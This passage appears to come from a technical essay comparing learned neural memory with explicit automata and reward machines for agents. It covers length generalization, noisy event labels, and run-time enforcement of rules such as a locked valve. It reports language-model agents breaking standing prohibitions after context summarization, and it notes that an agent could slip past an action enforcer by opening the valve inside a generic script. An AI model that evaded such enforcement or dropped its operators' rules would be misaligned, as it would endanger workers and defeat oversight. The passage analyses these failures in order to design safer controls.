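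Of three kinds of network trained on strings of up to 25 symbols and tested on strings of up to 57, the LSTM generalized best. On parity and on a task based on reordering five objects, the transformer did worse than both the LSTM and the LRU, a linear recurrent network with fixed factors. Making the transformer larger helped little on the reordering task. On parity, the transformer's internal states mostly reflected the current symbol and carried little information about whether the count was odd or even.

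The experiment did not include an agent with an explicit automaton. By construction, an agent that receives the automaton's state would only have to learn to check whether the final state is accepting, which would make parity and the reordering task equally easy.

Lu and colleagues saw a similar difference on simulated robots. Their scores put a random policy at 0 and a reference expert at 100:

| | Transformer | LSTM | LRU |
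|---|---|---|---|
| Positions or velocities hidden | 39.3 | 74.6 | 88.2 |
| Everything visible | 135.0 | 140.3 | 139.7 |

All three networks did about equally well when they didn't need memory, so the transformer's weakness in the first row probably comes from how it uses the history. The transformer did much better than the LSTM on tasks that only required remembering one early cue for a long time, so neither architecture is the safer choice for every kind of memory.

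Parac and colleagues compared learned memory with reward machines. In their office tasks, an agent moves around a grid and must complete steps in order, such as fetching coffee and then bringing it to the office. One agent used an LSTM as its memory. Others received the state of a handcrafted reward machine or of one learned from experience. All the agents learned with PPO.

The LSTM agent did not reliably solve any of the three office tasks, even with perfect sensors, while the agents with machines solved all three with the same sensors. The LSTM agent learned two of the three tasks that required touching moving colored balls in a given order, but more slowly than the agents with machines.

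An LSTM can easily store whether an agent has fetched coffee, so lack of memory capacity is an unlikely explanation. It is harder to learn from a rare reward that the coffee is worth remembering. Only the agents with machines received extra rewards for intermediate progress, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair. But on the coffee task, the agent that learned its machine reached nearly the same final performance without those rewards. The results are good evidence that an explicit machine makes such tasks easier to learn. The experiments measured average return, so they don't show how often a successfully trained LSTM would have a lapse.

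Learned memory can also work very well. In *Beyond Sliding Windows*, Nangue Tasse, Riemer and colleagues (2025) gave an agent room for only a few observations and let it learn which one to discard whenever a new one arrived. In one task, the agent sees a colored cue, walks down a corridor and has to turn toward the matching goal. Agents with room for two observations trained in a corridor of length 16 and still chose correctly in one of length one million, where agents that kept the latest 16 observations failed.

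This method learns to keep what helps it earn reward. Its convergence guarantee for Q-learning assumes that any two histories that leave the same memory also have the same expected future reward. A task with a violation state can easily break this assumption. For example, a robot might have to reach a goal of a certain color without touching lava, and stop and report if it does touch it. If it uses one of its two memory places for the current view and the other for the goal's color, it has no room to record whether it has touched lava. Its memory can then be the same in both cases, even though it should continue in one and stop in the other. A larger memory would solve this only if training gave the robot a reason to keep the record, whereas an automaton keeps it in a single bit from the start.

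### Rules that disappear from the context

A language-model agent usually receives its rules as text, such as "never open a locked valve". It then has to keep applying the rule and keep track of what is currently permitted, and it can fail at either. Agents obey prohibitions less reliably as a conversation gets longer. Long-running agents also summarize older context to save space, and a summary can leave out standing rules. Across seven models, violations rose from 0% to 30% when this happened.

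An agent that commits such a violation may still know that the valve is locked but no longer know that this matters, so the violation isn't a state-tracking error. One possible reason summaries omit prohibitions is that a rule nobody has tried to break doesn't come up again in the conversation, so it looks like a minor detail until it applies.

Software can repeat the rule and the current permission in every prompt, which adds only a few words, but the model still has to obey them. Agent-C, a system for language-model agents, enforces temporal rules (rules about the order of actions) at run time. For the valve, an enforcer would keep the automaton outside the model's context and update it after every logged event. If the agent tried to open the valve at 17:30 and the last relevant entry was a "lock" from 14:02, the enforcer would refuse the call, regardless of the length of the conversation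 or the quality of a summary.

The enforcer has to recognize the action, though. A call named "open valve" is easy to check, but the agent might be able to run a script that opens the valve as one of many steps. If the enforcer labels this call "run script", the automaton stays in Locked while the valve opens.

### Exact memory of the wrong events

An automaton's memory is only as good as its labels. Suppose that operators announce locks and unlocks by radio, and that a speech recognizer turns the announcements into events. One message in 100 is an "unlock". The recognizer detects 99% of these and wrongly reports an "unlock" for 1% of all other messages. The chance that a reported "unlock" is real is

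$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.01}{0.99 \times 0.01 + 0.01 \times 0.99} = 50\%$$

Among 1,000 messages, the automaton would receive about ten real unlocks and ten false ones. Whenever a false unlock arrived while the valve was locked, the automaton would grant permission until the next "lock", and the shield would let the agent open the valve. A network that misreads one permission in 10,000 from a clean digital log would be far safer than this automaton. Parac and colleagues work through a similar case, in which a 99% accurate coffee sensor gives only a 65% chance that the coffee machine is there.

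Their remedy is to replace the single state with a belief $b$, which gives each state a probability. If $\Pr[\ell]$ is the chance that the latest event was really $\ell$, the new belief is

$$b'(q') = \sum_{q}\sum_{\ell}\Pr[\ell]\;b(q)\;\mathbf{1}[\delta(q,\ell)=q']$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if event $\ell$ takes the automaton from $q$ to $q'$ and 0 otherwise. After a "lock" that is certain and one doubtful "unlock", the belief is 50% Locked and 50% Unlocked. A shield can then refuse to open the valve unless the probability of Locked is very small. This makes the agent wait more often, which is usually the cheaper mistake.

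The formula treats every report as independent evidence. In Parac and colleagues' example, an agent that stays next to a suspected coffee machine raises its belief that it has coffee from 65% to 88% and then 96%, although it has learned nothing new. In the plant, if the system replayed one misheard message twice, the belief in Locked would fall from 50% to 25% and then 12.5%.

Parac and colleagues' own method, Prob-IRM, must learn the reward machine from noisy events as well as use it. It samples several possible event histories from each noisy one, then searches for a simple machine that explains most of them. An earlier method that assumes perfect labels did well on the office tasks without noise but much worse with it. Prob-IRM solved these tasks when detections were 90% reliable, and solved the two easier ones at 80%. On the hardest task, visiting four places in order, its average fell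 at 80% because of one particularly difficult set of maps. When the researchers varied the number of places at 80% reliability, performance was high for up to three, declined at four and dropped sharply at five. Longer tasks leave fewer error-free histories to learn from.

A correct machine isn't always the best one when labels are noisy. When all the relevant sensors were noisy, the agent with the learned machine did better on the coffee task than the agent with the handcrafted one. The handcrafted machine correctly allows the agent to find coffee and reach the office in a single step, but false detections of both slowly built up belief that the agent had already finished. This false belief grew more slowly with the learned machine.

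### Exact enforcement of the wrong rule

The automaton also has to be correct. In the three-state table, one "unlock" cancels every earlier "lock". If two workers lock the valve and one unlocks it, the automaton moves to Unlocked while the other worker may still be in danger. A lapse makes an agent break the intended rule occasionally, but this error grants permission every time the situation occurs. The table has only twelve entries, though, so engineers can check each one and correct the mistake permanently. They can't inspect a trained network's rule this way.

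Learning the automaton from examples avoids some of this work, but it can miss a rule that no example breaks. Parac and colleagues describe a building where the agent can reach the office only by passing the coffee machine. A method that looks for the smallest automaton would learn "reach the office" and leave out the coffee, since every observed success fits the shorter rule. If all the training logs for the valve came from careful operators, a learned automaton might likewise treat every opening as permitted. The automata that Adriaensen and Maene extracted from transformers lacked the invalid state for a similar reason.

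Prob-IRM also assumes that the agent knows for certain when an episode has ended in success or failure. A supervisor can often judge whether coffee has arrived, but a violation at a plant might go unnoticed, and the learning method would then treat that episode as ordinary.

### When only learned memory will do

Engineers can't build an automaton for a rule they can't specify exactly. "Don't open the valve if the crew still seems to be working behind it" depends on signs that nobody has listed, so a network may have to learn from examples which earlier events matter. Much of the agent's ordinary work is also hard to specify in advance. A designer can't know which sentence in an operator's note will be useful three hours later, and a finite automaton can't store arbitrary text.

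An agent with a learned detector can still use an automaton as its memory. If the only evidence of a lock is a padlock in a video image, a network has to recognize the padlock, but an automaton can remember it. Learned memory has an advantage when detection errors depend on one another, as with the replayed radio message. Parac and colleagues describe an earlier approach that trains a recurrent network to estimate the reward machine's state from the whole sequence of noisy detections. Such a network can learn that three identical reports from the same place count as one. However, it needs correct labels during training, so someone has to establish, at least once, what really happened.
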